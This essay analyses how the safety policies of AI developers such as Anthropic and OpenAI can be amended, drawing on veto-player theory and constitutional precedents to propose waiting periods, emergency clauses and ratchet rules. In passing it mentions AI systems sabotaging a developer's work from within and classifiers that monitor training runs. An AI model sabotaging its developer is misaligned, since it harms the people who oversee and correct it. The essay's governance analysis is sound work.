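Adding an outside evaluator with a veto and an ideal point of 4 makes no difference, because any change that the board and the trustees both prefer also brings the policy closer to 4. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, a new veto player adds no constraint if it has the same preferences as an existing player or, when policies lie on a single line, if its ideal point falls between those of existing players. An evaluator with an ideal point of 7 would accept only policies between 6 and 8, so no loosening could pass. The number of bodies that must agree is therefore little guide to how hard the policy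 is to change unless one also knows how far apart their preferences are.

A supermajority requirement on the board works in much the same way. If a loosening needs four of seven votes, the median director decides whether it passes. If it needs five, the third-strictest director decides, and if it needs six, the second-strictest does. If all seven directors have the same ideal point, the threshold doesn't matter.

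The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. The board in the example would propose a policy just above 4, and the trustees would accept it because it is slightly closer to their ideal of 5 than the status quo of 6. Despite their veto, the trustees end up with almost the loosest policy they would accept.

The absorption rule also applies to the bottom row of the table. If the trustees always reach the same verdict as the board's majority, every figure in that row reverts to the figure for four directors. Some agreement is harmless, because both bodies will usually support sound changes, as they should. The danger is that both make the same mistake, which becomes likely if they rely on the same misleading report.

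### Article V and Canada's several thresholds

Article V of the US Constitution sets high thresholds and requires the consent of many separate bodies, but it gives the president no veto. Congress usually proposes amendments. Two thirds of the states, currently 34, can also require Congress to call a convention for proposing them, but they never have. Either way, three quarters of the states must ratify the amendment, and Congress chooses whether their legislatures or special state conventions will vote on it.

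The thirteen least populous states, which have less than 5% of the country's population, could together block an amendment. No state can block one alone, which limits what any one of them can demand for its agreement.

The choice between state legislatures and conventions can matter as much as the threshold. When Congress wanted to repeal Prohibition in 1933, many members expected the temperance movement to have too much influence in state legislatures. Congress could not lower the three-quarters requirement, but it could choose ratifying bodies with different preferences. It sent the repeal to conventions, where most delegates had run for or against repeal, and 36 of the 48 states ratified it in less than ten months.

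Canada's Constitution Act of 1982 sets different thresholds for different subjects, roughly as Buchanan and Tullock recommend. Most amendments need the consent of the federal Parliament and the legislatures of at least seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half of the population. Changes to the monarchy, the composition of the Supreme Court or the amendment procedure itself need the consent of Parliament and all ten legislatures. Anthropic's policy has no such protection for its own amendment clause.

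The unanimity rule soon blocked a package of amendments called the Meech Lake Accord, which the prime minister and all ten premiers had agreed on in 1987. Parts of it needed unanimity, so every provincial legislature had to ratify it within three years. In June 1990, days before the deadline, the Manitoba legislature could vote in time only if all its members agreed to waive the usual notice. Elijah Harper, a First Nations member, refused because the accord ignored Indigenous peoples. Newfoundland then held no vote either, and the accord lapsed.

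### Five bodies at Anthropic

Applying veto-player theory to a developer requires three facts about each body that might restrain it: who picks the body's members, whether the body must consent or is only consulted, and what it knows. Anthropic discloses more of this information than most developers do. The table covers changes to Anthropic's safety policy, the RSP, as described in the version in force since July 2026.

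| Body | Who picks it | Role in changing the RSP | What it sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | The trust elects four of seven directors; shareholders elect three | Must consent | Risk Reports and internal feedback, usually after management has approved the report |
| Board's safety and risk committee | Consists of two directors whom the trust elected | No separate vote | What the board sees |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees elect new trustees | Consulted | What the board sees, plus regular briefings |
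| Staff | Management | None | At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report |
| Outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | None | The Risk Report, with redactions only where the law requires them or to protect legal rights |

The split of the board seats comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post that describes the company before its planned share offering. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Requiring the committee's consent would add protection only if at least one of them was stricter than the board's median director.

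The trust poses a similar problem. If the four directors it elects agree with the trustees, they already hold a majority on the board, and a separate veto for the trust is redundant. The veto would matter if the directors came to disagree with the trustees. That could easily happen, because directors work closely with the executives and have to weigh the stockholders' interests.

The figure of 71% is probably too low for Anthropic. The chief executive proposes any change to the RSP, so he will almost certainly vote for it. A loosening then needs only three of the other six directors, which happens 82% of the time if each has a 60% chance of backing it. loops also reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in October 2026 and that the chief executive breaks ties. On a board of six, he needs only two other votes, which raises the probability to 91%. If his sister Daniela Amodei,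 the company's president, votes with him, he needs only one more, and the probability is 97%. Nobody outside the boardroom knows how the directors vote. But while that seat stays empty, a change could pass even if all three directors elected by the trust opposed it.

An earlier version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation required certain matters to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders. On a full board of seven, 61% means five votes. A confidential agreement listed the matters, and the role of the investors' director suggests that the rule was meant to protect investors. Anthropic could adopt the same threshold for loosening the RSP.

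### What needs the trust's approval

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) normally lets the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead with a model. They approve the Risk Report and then share it with the board and the trust. The trust can veto only the choice of outside reviewers and any Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models. The company must consult the board on the choice of reviewers but doesn't need its approval. These roles are reversed for amendments to the policy, which require the board's approval and consultation with the trust.

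The trust can also act alone. It can request an outside review, and it can declare that the public version of a report leaves out too much for a safety researcher to judge the conclusions. If the report covers a "highly capable" model, that declaration triggers the mandatory review. The board, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each make the same declaration. This is the opposite of a veto rule, because any one of the four can start the review.

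The approval requirement for marginal-risk arguments has a weaker trigger. The policy requires approval if the argument plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, but it does not specify who decides whether the argument played such a role. Presumably the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, since they run the process, but they are the people the approval rule is supposed to restrain. Anthropic could fix this by letting the trust make that judgement too.

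It is also unclear whether the mandatory outside review now applies. In November, Anthropic said it had met the research threshold that also defines highly capable models. But the review rule refers to models, and Zinner notes that the announcement was about the direction of the company's research, so Anthropic could argue that no model has yet triggered the rule. The trust can avoid the question by requesting a review.

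Williams and Freund would like Anthropic to require board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability, which they think would burden the company relatively little. By Tsebelis's reasoning, this would help to the extent that the directors and the chief executive differ in what they want.

### Whether the bodies can think for themselves

The trustees come from varied fields. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined the trust. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports the appointment of the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October, and lists the national security expert Richard Fontaine as another member. They are unlikely to share a technology executive's outlook. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance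 body, not an AI safety body". Trustees who can't check a technical claim have to rely on someone else's judgment, and most of their information about the models comes from management. The trust and the board are therefore liable to make the same mistake on technical questions.

Outside reviewers could correct for this. Anthropic requires them to have experience with dangerous-capability evaluations, and bars anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with someone there. They receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment in public. The policy doesn't yet require the board and the trust to wait for those comments, so when their approval is necessary, they could give it before the reviewers finish. Anthropic says it will try to have the review completed first and may require this later. Waiting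 for the review would do more to make the trust's vote independent than adding another trustee would, since the reviewers work from the full report and don't answer to management.

Staff know more than any of the other bodies, and management asks for their feedback on the Risk Report, but they have no vote. They can still have something close to a veto in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days. The staff used their power against the board meant to oversee the company, so a formal veto for staff would not necessarily make a safety policy stricter.

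### Consultation and consent

A body without a veto can still embarrass a board that ignores it, but only if others know that it objected. Anthropic has committed to publishing changes to the RSP, but not what the trust said about them, so the changelog would not have to include an objection from the trustees.

The US Constitution requires the Senate's "advice and consent" for treaties, and consent requires a two-thirds vote of the senators present. In August 1789, George Washington went to the Senate in person for advice on negotiating with the Creek nation. The senators wanted to refer his questions to a committee, and he left annoyed. Presidents have since mostly negotiated first and gone to the Senate afterwards. Seeking advice became largely optional, but presidents still seek consent because a treaty can't take effect under that clause without it.

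Consultation gives the trust more influence than the word suggests, because the trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors who consult them. But replacing a director is a drastic response to one bad amendment, which may already be in force by then. Anthropic does protect the trust itself with a consent requirement. According to loops, converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock requires both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders.

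### Hold-up

The main drawback of requiring several bodies to consent is hold-up, in which one body refuses a change it has no real objection to in order to win concessions from the others. Suppose a change is worth 100 to a company and needs the agreement of three bodies. If each demands a concession worth 40, the total of 120 exceeds the value of the change, so it fails, even though everyone would have gained from a deal with smaller concessions.

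From the middle of the seventeenth century, a single deputy in Poland's parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, a notorious right known as the *liberum veto*. Foreign powers found that bribing one deputy was cheaper than persuading a majority, and for much of the eighteenth century the parliament passed hardly any laws.

Harper, by contrast, wanted no payment for his refusal in Manitoba and had a serious objection. But an amendment rule that lets a legislator block a change on principle also lets a bribed deputy block one, so a designer who wants that protection has to accept some risk of bribery.

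At a large AI developer, a veto would give its holder considerable bargaining power. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or about $1.3 billion a week. Delaying one model would put only part of that at risk, but trustees who could delay a release for a month might be tempted to ask for something unrelated in exchange for their approval, such as more money for a favourite cause.

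The best reply is that a veto holder gains from hold-up only if it wants something the other side can give. Anthropic's trustees own no equity in the company, and because they elect each other, management cannot reward them with another term. A panel is also harder to capture than one person. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the prospectus provides for five trustees. Under majority voting, three would have to take part in the hold-up, though the trust agreement isn't public and the trust may use a different rule. The company could reduce the risk further by limiting the veto to written grounds, requiring the trustees to publish their reasons, and treating silence after a fixed period as consent.

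The harm done by a refusal also depends on what happens in the meantime. If the trust blocked a loosening of the RSP, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models under the existing safeguards, so a delay would usually be bearable. The trust's veto over marginal-risk arguments is more disruptive because it can stop a new model. But Anthropic makes that argument only after concluding that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and waiting a few weeks for a second opinion then seems reasonable. The trustees are probably more likely to agree too easily than to hold out for too much, because so much money is at stake and management supplies most of their information.

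## Waiting periods and double votes

An amendment rule can make people wait before they change something, rather than require more of them to agree. The wait only delays the change unless the pressure for it passes in the meantime, or people who would lose by it use the time to organise against it.

### Notice, a second vote and an election

The mildest kind of delay is notice before a vote. New York's constitution, for example, requires a bill to be on legislators' desks in its final form for three legislative days before they can pass it. Outsiders have time to read the bill and object, but its supporters need to win only one round of voting.

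Each chamber of Italy's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, at least three months apart, so that legislators who acted in haste can think again. But many crises last longer than three months. During the euro debt crisis, Italy wrote a balanced-budget rule into its constitution in less than five months, between November 2011 and April 2012.

Sweden puts a general election between the two votes, so different people may cast the second one. Parliament must pass the same text both times, and ordinary majorities have traditionally been enough. At least nine months must pass between the proposal's arrival in the chamber and the election. The constitution committee can shorten this period by a five-sixths vote, but no majority can skip the election. In 2022, Turkey was holding up Sweden's application to join NATO, partly over Swedish terrorism law. Sweden was already changing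 its constitution to allow limits on freedom of association for terrorist groups, but parliament had to wait until after the September election to hold the second vote, which it did in November.

Massachusetts has a similar rule. Two successive legislatures must approve an amendment in joint session before it goes to the voters. After the state's highest court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage in November 2003, the legislature voted 105 to 92 for an amendment that would have banned it and created civil unions instead. By the time the next legislature voted, in September 2005, thousands of same-sex couples had married, and the amendment lost by 157 to 39. Some legislators had changed their minds after seeing that the marriages made little other difference. Others still opposed same-sex marriage but disliked the civil unions and hoped for a stricter ban. That ban needed votes from only 50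 of the 200 legislators in each of two successive legislatures. It got 62 in January 2007 but only 45 that June, after another election and a long campaign against it.

The wait in Massachusetts gave legislators evidence as well as time to calm down. Same-sex marriages went ahead in the meantime, so legislators could see what they were voting to stop. A waiting period for an AI safety policy would produce similar evidence only if the old rule stayed in force and someone reported how it was working.

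An election between two board votes would protect a safety policy only if the people who elect the directors care about safety. Shareholders usually gain when a company loosens its policy. At Anthropic, the trust elects four of the seven directors, so if those elections fell between the two votes, the trustees could stop a loosening by electing directors who oppose it, even without a formal veto.

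### Finland's urgent route

Finland's ordinary procedure resembles Sweden's. Parliament approves a constitutional amendment by a simple majority, and after the next election the new parliament must adopt it by two thirds of the votes cast. But if five sixths of those voting declare the proposal urgent, the same parliament can adopt it at once by two thirds. The second vote is then nearly a formality, since few members will call a proposal urgent and then vote against it.

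Under the urgent route, the proposal waits only if a large enough minority insists. If all 200 members vote, any 34 can force it to wait for an election. This protects a medium-sized opposition party well, but it does much less for people whom no such party represents, because voters lose their say whenever members are nearly unanimous.

A delay is supposed to guard against panic, but politicians are often nearly unanimous in a panic as well as in a real emergency, so a five-sixths vote isn't enough to distinguish the two. In July 2024, after Russia had let asylum seekers through to the Finnish border, parliament used the same procedure to pass a temporary exception to the constitution that allowed border guards to turn people back without considering their asylum claims. It passed by 167 to 31, with two more votes in favour than the law required. The exception was supposed to last a year,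 but in 2025 parliament extended it to the end of 2026.

On a board of seven, a five-sixths majority requires six votes, so any two directors could insist on the full wait. Under the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic's full board, the directors would have a 23% chance of declaring a loosening urgent and an 82% chance of passing it by a simple majority. But the calculation assumes that directors decide independently, and they are least likely to do so when management tells them all that the company is in danger.

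### How long is long enough?

Developers often face pressure from a rival's better model. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. It found that the lead on this index changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

Some of those changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, for example, led one after the other for a total of 194 days. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. The seven-week figure therefore exaggerates how often one company overtakes another, but is a reasonable guide to how long a particular model stays ahead.

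| Wait | New leading models in that time, at the median pace | What the wait would probably stop | What it would only postpone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Usually none | A loosening that depends on nobody outside noticing it | A loosening in response to a rival's new model |
| Three months | About two | A loosening meant to get one model out, or to answer one rival release | A loosening based on a lasting view of the competition |
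| One year | About seven | A loosening tied to one generation of products or one round of fundraising | A loosening that would pay whichever model was ahead |

A two-week wait is too short for competitive pressure to pass, because the rival's model will probably still be in front. Three months is long enough in most cases. Of the 16 models that took the lead after GPT-4 and had lost it by June 2026, only o1 and o1-mini held it for more than three months. But the next leader may also belong to a rival, so the company may face the same pressure at the second vote. The board could therefore record its reasons at the first vote and state at the second whether they still hold. If it wanted to loosen a safeguard because of a rival model that has since been overtaken, it would have to find another reason.

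Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026, mainly because it thought that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. A one-year waiting period would have kept the promise in force until February 2027. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, almost three months before that period would have ended, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The new policy left Anthropic free to do this, and the pause was narrower than the old commitment, which also covered training. Still, the company's view of when a pause makes sense seems to have changed considerably in nine months.

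A year is also a long time to keep a badly drafted threshold. A wait of two or three months, followed by a second vote, seems a better default for most changes that loosen a commitment, with a year reserved for the few commitments that matter most.

### The footnote of May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 safeguards. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the part of ASL-3 that deals with the theft of model weights.

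The change was in a footnote. The main text of both versions listed employees among the attackers that Anthropic had to guard against. In version 2.1 of the policy, in effect from 31 March, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, in effect from 14 May, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

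A "sophisticated" insider here meant anyone, regardless of skill, who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. A basic insider was someone who had neither standing nor temporary access. An employee who could request access but hadn't yet done so seems to fit both definitions.

Anthropic called this a minor revision on its website. In the changelog, it argued that the danger from biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without working safeguards. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated AI research, it said the danger generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from within. If theft hardly mattered for automated research, it is unclear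 why the same policy required ASL-3 security, which protects against theft, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

The day after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, accused the company of lowering its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), he pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees had the relevant access. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an insider's account, so he doubted that a company could be well protected against them without also guarding against insiders. He also suspected that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, so the company might have been in breach before the change. He acknowledged that there were innocent explanations, and thought that a temporary gap in security was not a big deal for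 this particular model.

Anthropic's security may have been better than the footnote required. When it launched the model, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Both would make it harder for an employee acting alone to steal the weights. Anthropic also promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. But it has not published enough for outsiders to check whether it met the old standard.

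Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could update its policy at any time, because changes require board approval and consultation with the trust. That procedure has no minimum length. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic committed to publishing changes before they took effect, but by version 3.4, of July 2026, it allowed itself to publish them on the same day.

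### What 60 days' notice would have changed

If Anthropic had needed to give 60 days' notice, a change announced on 14 May could not have taken effect until 13 July, 52 days after the launch. The company would have had to meet the old standard, postpone the launch or find another way to proceed.

The policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as ASL-3, provided they shared their plan with the board and the trust. If Anthropic's security did not meet the requirement in the old footnote, the company would probably have used this route and launched on time. But someone would have had to explain to the directors and trustees how it would deal with employees who had access to the weights. This is a modest gain, well short of the outside visibility and auditing that Greenblatt called for.

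The company might also have argued that its security already met the old standard. The phrase "most insider risk" is vague, and the policy left the same two executives to interpret unintentionally ambiguous wording. A notice rule does not prevent a developer from interpreting the old text in its own favor until the new text takes effect.

Postponing the launch would have hurt Anthropic more, but the company had no lead on Epoch's index to lose, because OpenAI's o3 had come out a month earlier with a higher score. Anthropic could also have avoided any postponement by announcing the change by 23 March. When it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it said that its next models might need ASL-3, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes its preparations for that possibility. A 60-day rule is therefore a small burden if a company sees the need for a change well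 in advance. The burden is greater if the company wants to loosen a requirement because it discovers just before a launch that the requirement is inconvenient, and this is the kind of loosening that most needs a delay.

Greenblatt objected nine days after the change took effect, when the model was already on sale. A rule requiring even two weeks' public notice would also have let him object while the board could still withdraw the change.

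### Emergencies

A developer under attack will usually want to tighten its rules, and there is no reason to make it wait. Occasionally, it may need to loosen a rule and be unable to wait out a sixty-day notice period. For example, intruders might be inside a data centre, and the quickest way to protect the model weights might be to move them to a site that doesn't meet the policy's security standard. Or hackers might be shutting down hospitals, and the people defending them might need a model that the company has promised not to release without further safeguards.

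The company then needs permission to set aside one requirement for a short time, not to amend the policy. If the exception allows permanent changes, managers will be tempted to use it for changes they wanted anyway.

Exceptions to waiting periods often become routine. In New York, the governor can waive the three-day wait by certifying that an immediate vote is necessary. Governors have done this for many major bills, including some of their own, and in 2005 the state's highest court declined to review whether the facts they gave were sufficient. US federal agencies must normally publish a proposed regulation and invite comments, but they can skip this step for "good cause". The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules without a proposal over an eight-year period, usually for good cause. Anthropic similarly widened its emergency exception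 in 2024 to cover careless competitors.

An exception for a developer with a seven-member board and an independent trust could read as follows:

> The chief executive may suspend a named requirement of this policy for up to 14 days if following it would worsen the damage from an attack in progress. A competitor's model is not a ground for suspension. The suspension ends after 24 hours unless the trust has agreed to it. The board may renew it once, for up to 14 days, by six votes and with the trust's agreement. Suspensions may not total more than 30 days in any year. The company will publish each suspension and its reasons within 30 days. Changes to this clause require the full waiting period.

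The chief executive can act at once under this clause, but cannot decide alone that the emergency continues. Similarly, a state of emergency declared under South Africa's constitution lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of members, and later ones need 60%. The draft clause delays publication because an immediate announcement could reveal to the attacker where the company's defences are weak.

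The annual limit exists because a large AI developer's systems are under attack almost all the time, and the company could otherwise always cite an attack in progress. Even with the limit, the trust would have to decide within a day, each time, whether the requirement was really making that attack worse, probably relying on what the company's own security team told it.

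## Rules that make loosening harder than tightening

A waiting period that covers every amendment also delays the stricter rules a developer may want after an attack. A ratchet rule avoids this by making loosening harder than tightening. For example, a board could tighten its safety policy by an ordinary vote, but would need five of seven votes and two months' notice to loosen it.

A ratchet rule needs a baseline, a level of protection that later versions may not easily fall below. It also needs a test of whether a proposed change falls below the baseline, and someone to apply that test before the change takes effect. If the test comes later, the developer can act on the looser text while other people argue about it. Lawmakers have tried such rules in climate policy, trade and elections, and a different part has caused trouble in each area.

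### Climate pledges and the moving baseline

Countries in the 2015 Paris Agreement submit a new emissions pledge every five years. Under Article 4(3), each pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the country's current one. The drafters chose "will" over "shall", the usual word for a binding duty, and nobody can reject a pledge that falls short.

In 2015, Brazil indicated that it would cut its emissions to 43% below their 2005 level by 2030. It submitted the same percentage in December 2020, but by then it had raised its estimate of its 2005 emissions from about 2.1 billion tonnes to 2.8 billion, so a 43% cut allowed about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. Brazil went back to 1.2 billion in 2023, after a change of government.

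A safety policy can loosen in the same way if its baseline moves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) guards against one version of this. It compares the help a model would give a novice trying to make a biological weapon with the help available from 2021 tools. If the baseline were the tools currently available, every careless release by a competitor would make OpenAI's next model look less dangerous.

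### Labour and environmental standards in the EU-UK trade agreement

The trade agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom has a firmer baseline. Neither side may weaken its labour or environmental protections below their level at the end of 2020 in a way that affects trade or investment between them. A government can breach this clause without changing any law, by failing to enforce existing ones. A similar clause in a safety policy might have applied when OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team without changing the framework's text.

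The test is hard to meet because the complaining side must show an effect on trade or investment. In 2017, an arbitration panel applying similar wording in a trade agreement between the United States and Central American countries found that Guatemala had failed to enforce its labour law at several workplaces. The United States still lost because it had not proved enough of an effect on trade. A complaint under the EU-UK clause also comes after protections have been weakened, and it must go through consultations and a panel of experts before the complaining side can retaliate.

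Because the baseline stays at its 2020 level, Britain could adopt a stricter rule in 2027 and drop it in 2030 without a breach, so the clause is more a floor than a ratchet.

### Preclearance under the Voting Rights Act

Section 5 of the US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties to get federal approval, called preclearance, before changing any voting rule. It covered places with a history of racial discrimination in voting, mostly in the South. Local officials had to show the attorney general or a federal court in Washington that the change had neither a discriminatory purpose nor a discriminatory effect. If the attorney general did not object within 60 days, the change could go ahead.

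In *Beer v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that section 5 prohibited only retrogression, a change that left minority voters worse off than before. Black residents made up about 45% of the population of New Orleans, but they had no clear majority of registered voters in any of the five council districts. A new map gave them a majority in one. A lower court rejected the map as still unfair, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision because the map was not retrogressive. Similarly, a ratchet on a safety policy would protect a weak first policy as much as a strong one, and it would not require a stricter policy even if the models became far more dangerous.

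In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed preclearance, because Congress had relied on data from decades earlier. Section 5 and its test remained law, but they applied almost nowhere. Within hours, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had blocked under section 5 the year before. Opponents now had to sue to stop a law already in force. An appeals court found in 2016 that the law had a discriminatory effect, but by then Texas had used it in the 2014 elections.

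The attorney general objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade of preclearance, but to only 0.16% in the decade before Congress renewed it in 2006. The majority in *Shelby County* took this decline as a sign that preclearance was no longer needed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in dissent, thought preclearance itself was deterring discrimination. If an outside reviewer never objected to a developer's amendments, people could similarly disagree about whether the review was unnecessary or was deterring the developer from proposing harmful ones.

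### When a revision is both stricter and looser

Suppose a developer's policy is to test models only for cyberattack skills. If a model can complete an attack that would take an expert 10 hours, classifiers must screen every message. The developer then adds a test for whether models sabotage its own work, raises the cyber threshold to 40 hours, and replaces the screening rule with a duty to keep overall risk low.

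| Model | Under the old policy | Under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completes 20-hour attacks, no sabotage | Classifiers screen every message | No cyber safeguards required |
| Completes 5-hour attacks, sabotages the company's work | No safeguards required | The company must deal with the sabotage before release |
| Completes 50-hour attacks, no sabotage | Classifiers screen every message | Whatever management thinks keeps overall risk low |

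A revision clearly does not loosen a policy if the old text already allowed everything the new text allows. Here the new policy allows the first model without screening, which the old one forbade, but it also bans releasing the second model as it is, which used to be allowed. Whether the policy is weaker overall depends on which models the company will build and how much harm each could do. Nobody can tell whether it is weaker for the third model until management has made its judgement. A rule that only forbids "weakening" therefore gives no single answer on whether this revision is permitted.

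OpenAI's April 2025 revision was similarly mixed. It made AI self-improvement its own category, moved nuclear and radiological risks to a less demanding category, and dropped persuasion from the framework. The first edition (OpenAI, 2023) allowed deployment only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The new edition allows deployment once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the text sets no level of assurance for the safeguards and so isn't much of a commitment.

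### Three ways to classify a change

**Clause-by-clause comparison** treats each weaker clause as a loosening, whatever the rest of the revision does. The board in the example could adopt the sabotage test at once but would need the harder procedure for the other two changes. This stops a developer from offsetting a lost safeguard with extra tests. It also stops good trades, and a developer that meant the new test to make up for the weaker clauses may withdraw it.

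American redistricting law has at different times allowed and rejected such trades. Georgia had redrawn its state senate districts so that black voters had fewer safe seats but some influence in more districts. In 2003, the Supreme Court allowed courts to weigh that loss against that gain. Congress overrode the decision in 2006 and made minority voters' ability to elect their preferred candidates the test, evidently because legislators trusted a narrow test more than an overall judgement.

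Comparing old and new clauses cannot show whether a commitment has been loosened if the old clause left the requirement unspecified. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework did not specify those safeguards, so whatever OpenAI later chose could not count as a loosening.

**An outside classifier** could judge the revision as a whole, as the attorney general did under section 5. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Classifying amendments to the framework is a different job, but people who have examined the safeguards from inside would know better than most what a new wording permits. OpenAI's protocols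 for the pilot cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which a classifier would need too. After *Shelby County*, a drafter should also protect the classifier's appointment, because a board could otherwise keep the ratchet in its policy and stop appointing anyone to apply it.

Under **a presumption of loosening**, every doubtful change goes through the harder procedure. The whole example revision would then have to wait, unless the company split off the new test. Mistaking a harmless clarification for loosening usually does little damage, since it only delays the change. But Anthropic revised its policy four times in less than five months in 2026, and if each revision had needed two months' notice, the company might have stopped clarifying the text.

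Presuming that a doubtful change is a loosening seems the best default if an outside classifier can lift the presumption quickly. The classifier would have two weeks to certify that the change was not a loosening. If it did not respond, the presumption would stand, whereas under section 5 a change went through if there was no response.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's framework also has a clause about loosening in response to competitors. It applies if another developer develops or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

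- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

In its announcement, OpenAI shortened the first part to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that sentence. The full clause is more careful, and the duty to acknowledge an adjustment would at least let outsiders object. But OpenAI itself decides whether each condition is met, and the baseline is the competitor's safeguards, so the weaker those are, the further OpenAI may lower its own. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet, since a dangerous capability already available elsewhere adds less risk when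 OpenAI offers it too.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has also committed to making a significant effort to tighten its safeguards to match a competitor's if it has strong evidence that the competitor's are more effective and the cost is comparable.

The conditions on OpenAI's competitor clause may matter less than they seem to, because the framework has another way to justify weaker safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including competitors' models and their safeguards. The clause's conditions do not apply to that assessment, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because a competitor was careless, without any public acknowledgement.

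The clause still seems to be in force. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still using the 2025 text when it placed Astra at that level. It does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November, or to have announced any adjustment under the clause. It might struggle to confirm what the clause requires it to. In an essay of 30 November, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI acknowledged that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

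OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that California can enforce, has no such clause. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels until it has reduced them. OpenAI decides what is acceptable and can amend this document too. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", whether they tighten or loosen the commitments.

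### Would developers promise less?

A developer that knows it cannot weaken a commitment later may promise less at the start. Martin Weitzman analysed a related problem in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In his model, a factory manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit above his target, but planners then raise the next target by a fraction *λ* of the excess. At an interest rate *r*, an extra unit is worth only *br*/(*r* + *λ*) to him, because it makes his later targets harder to beat. If *r* is 10% and planners add 30% of any excess to the next target, he works as if the bonus were a quarter of its real size.

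This applies most directly to a ratchet whose baseline is a developer's actual conduct. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began requiring classifiers that sample every token of its most capable models' training runs and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI might have hesitated to adopt the system if it had been required to keep it forever. The baseline should therefore be the written policy, and the developer should be able to try a new safeguard for, say, a year before the ratchet covers it.

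Making promises hard to loosen can also lead parties to promise less. Members of the World Trade Organization promise maximum tariffs, and generally owe other members compensation if they raise those maximums. India's maximums average about 50%, roughly three times the tariffs it actually charges, so it can raise most tariffs without negotiating with anyone. A developer under a ratchet could similarly leave itself room by promising much weaker safeguards than it uses.

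Suppose a safety promise earns a developer goodwill worth 10 a year and costs 4 a year to keep. In the second year, there is a 20% chance that fierce competition raises the cost to 100. If the developer can withdraw the promise freely, its expected value over the two years is 10.8. If the developer can never withdraw it, the expected value is −7.2, so the developer won't make the promise.

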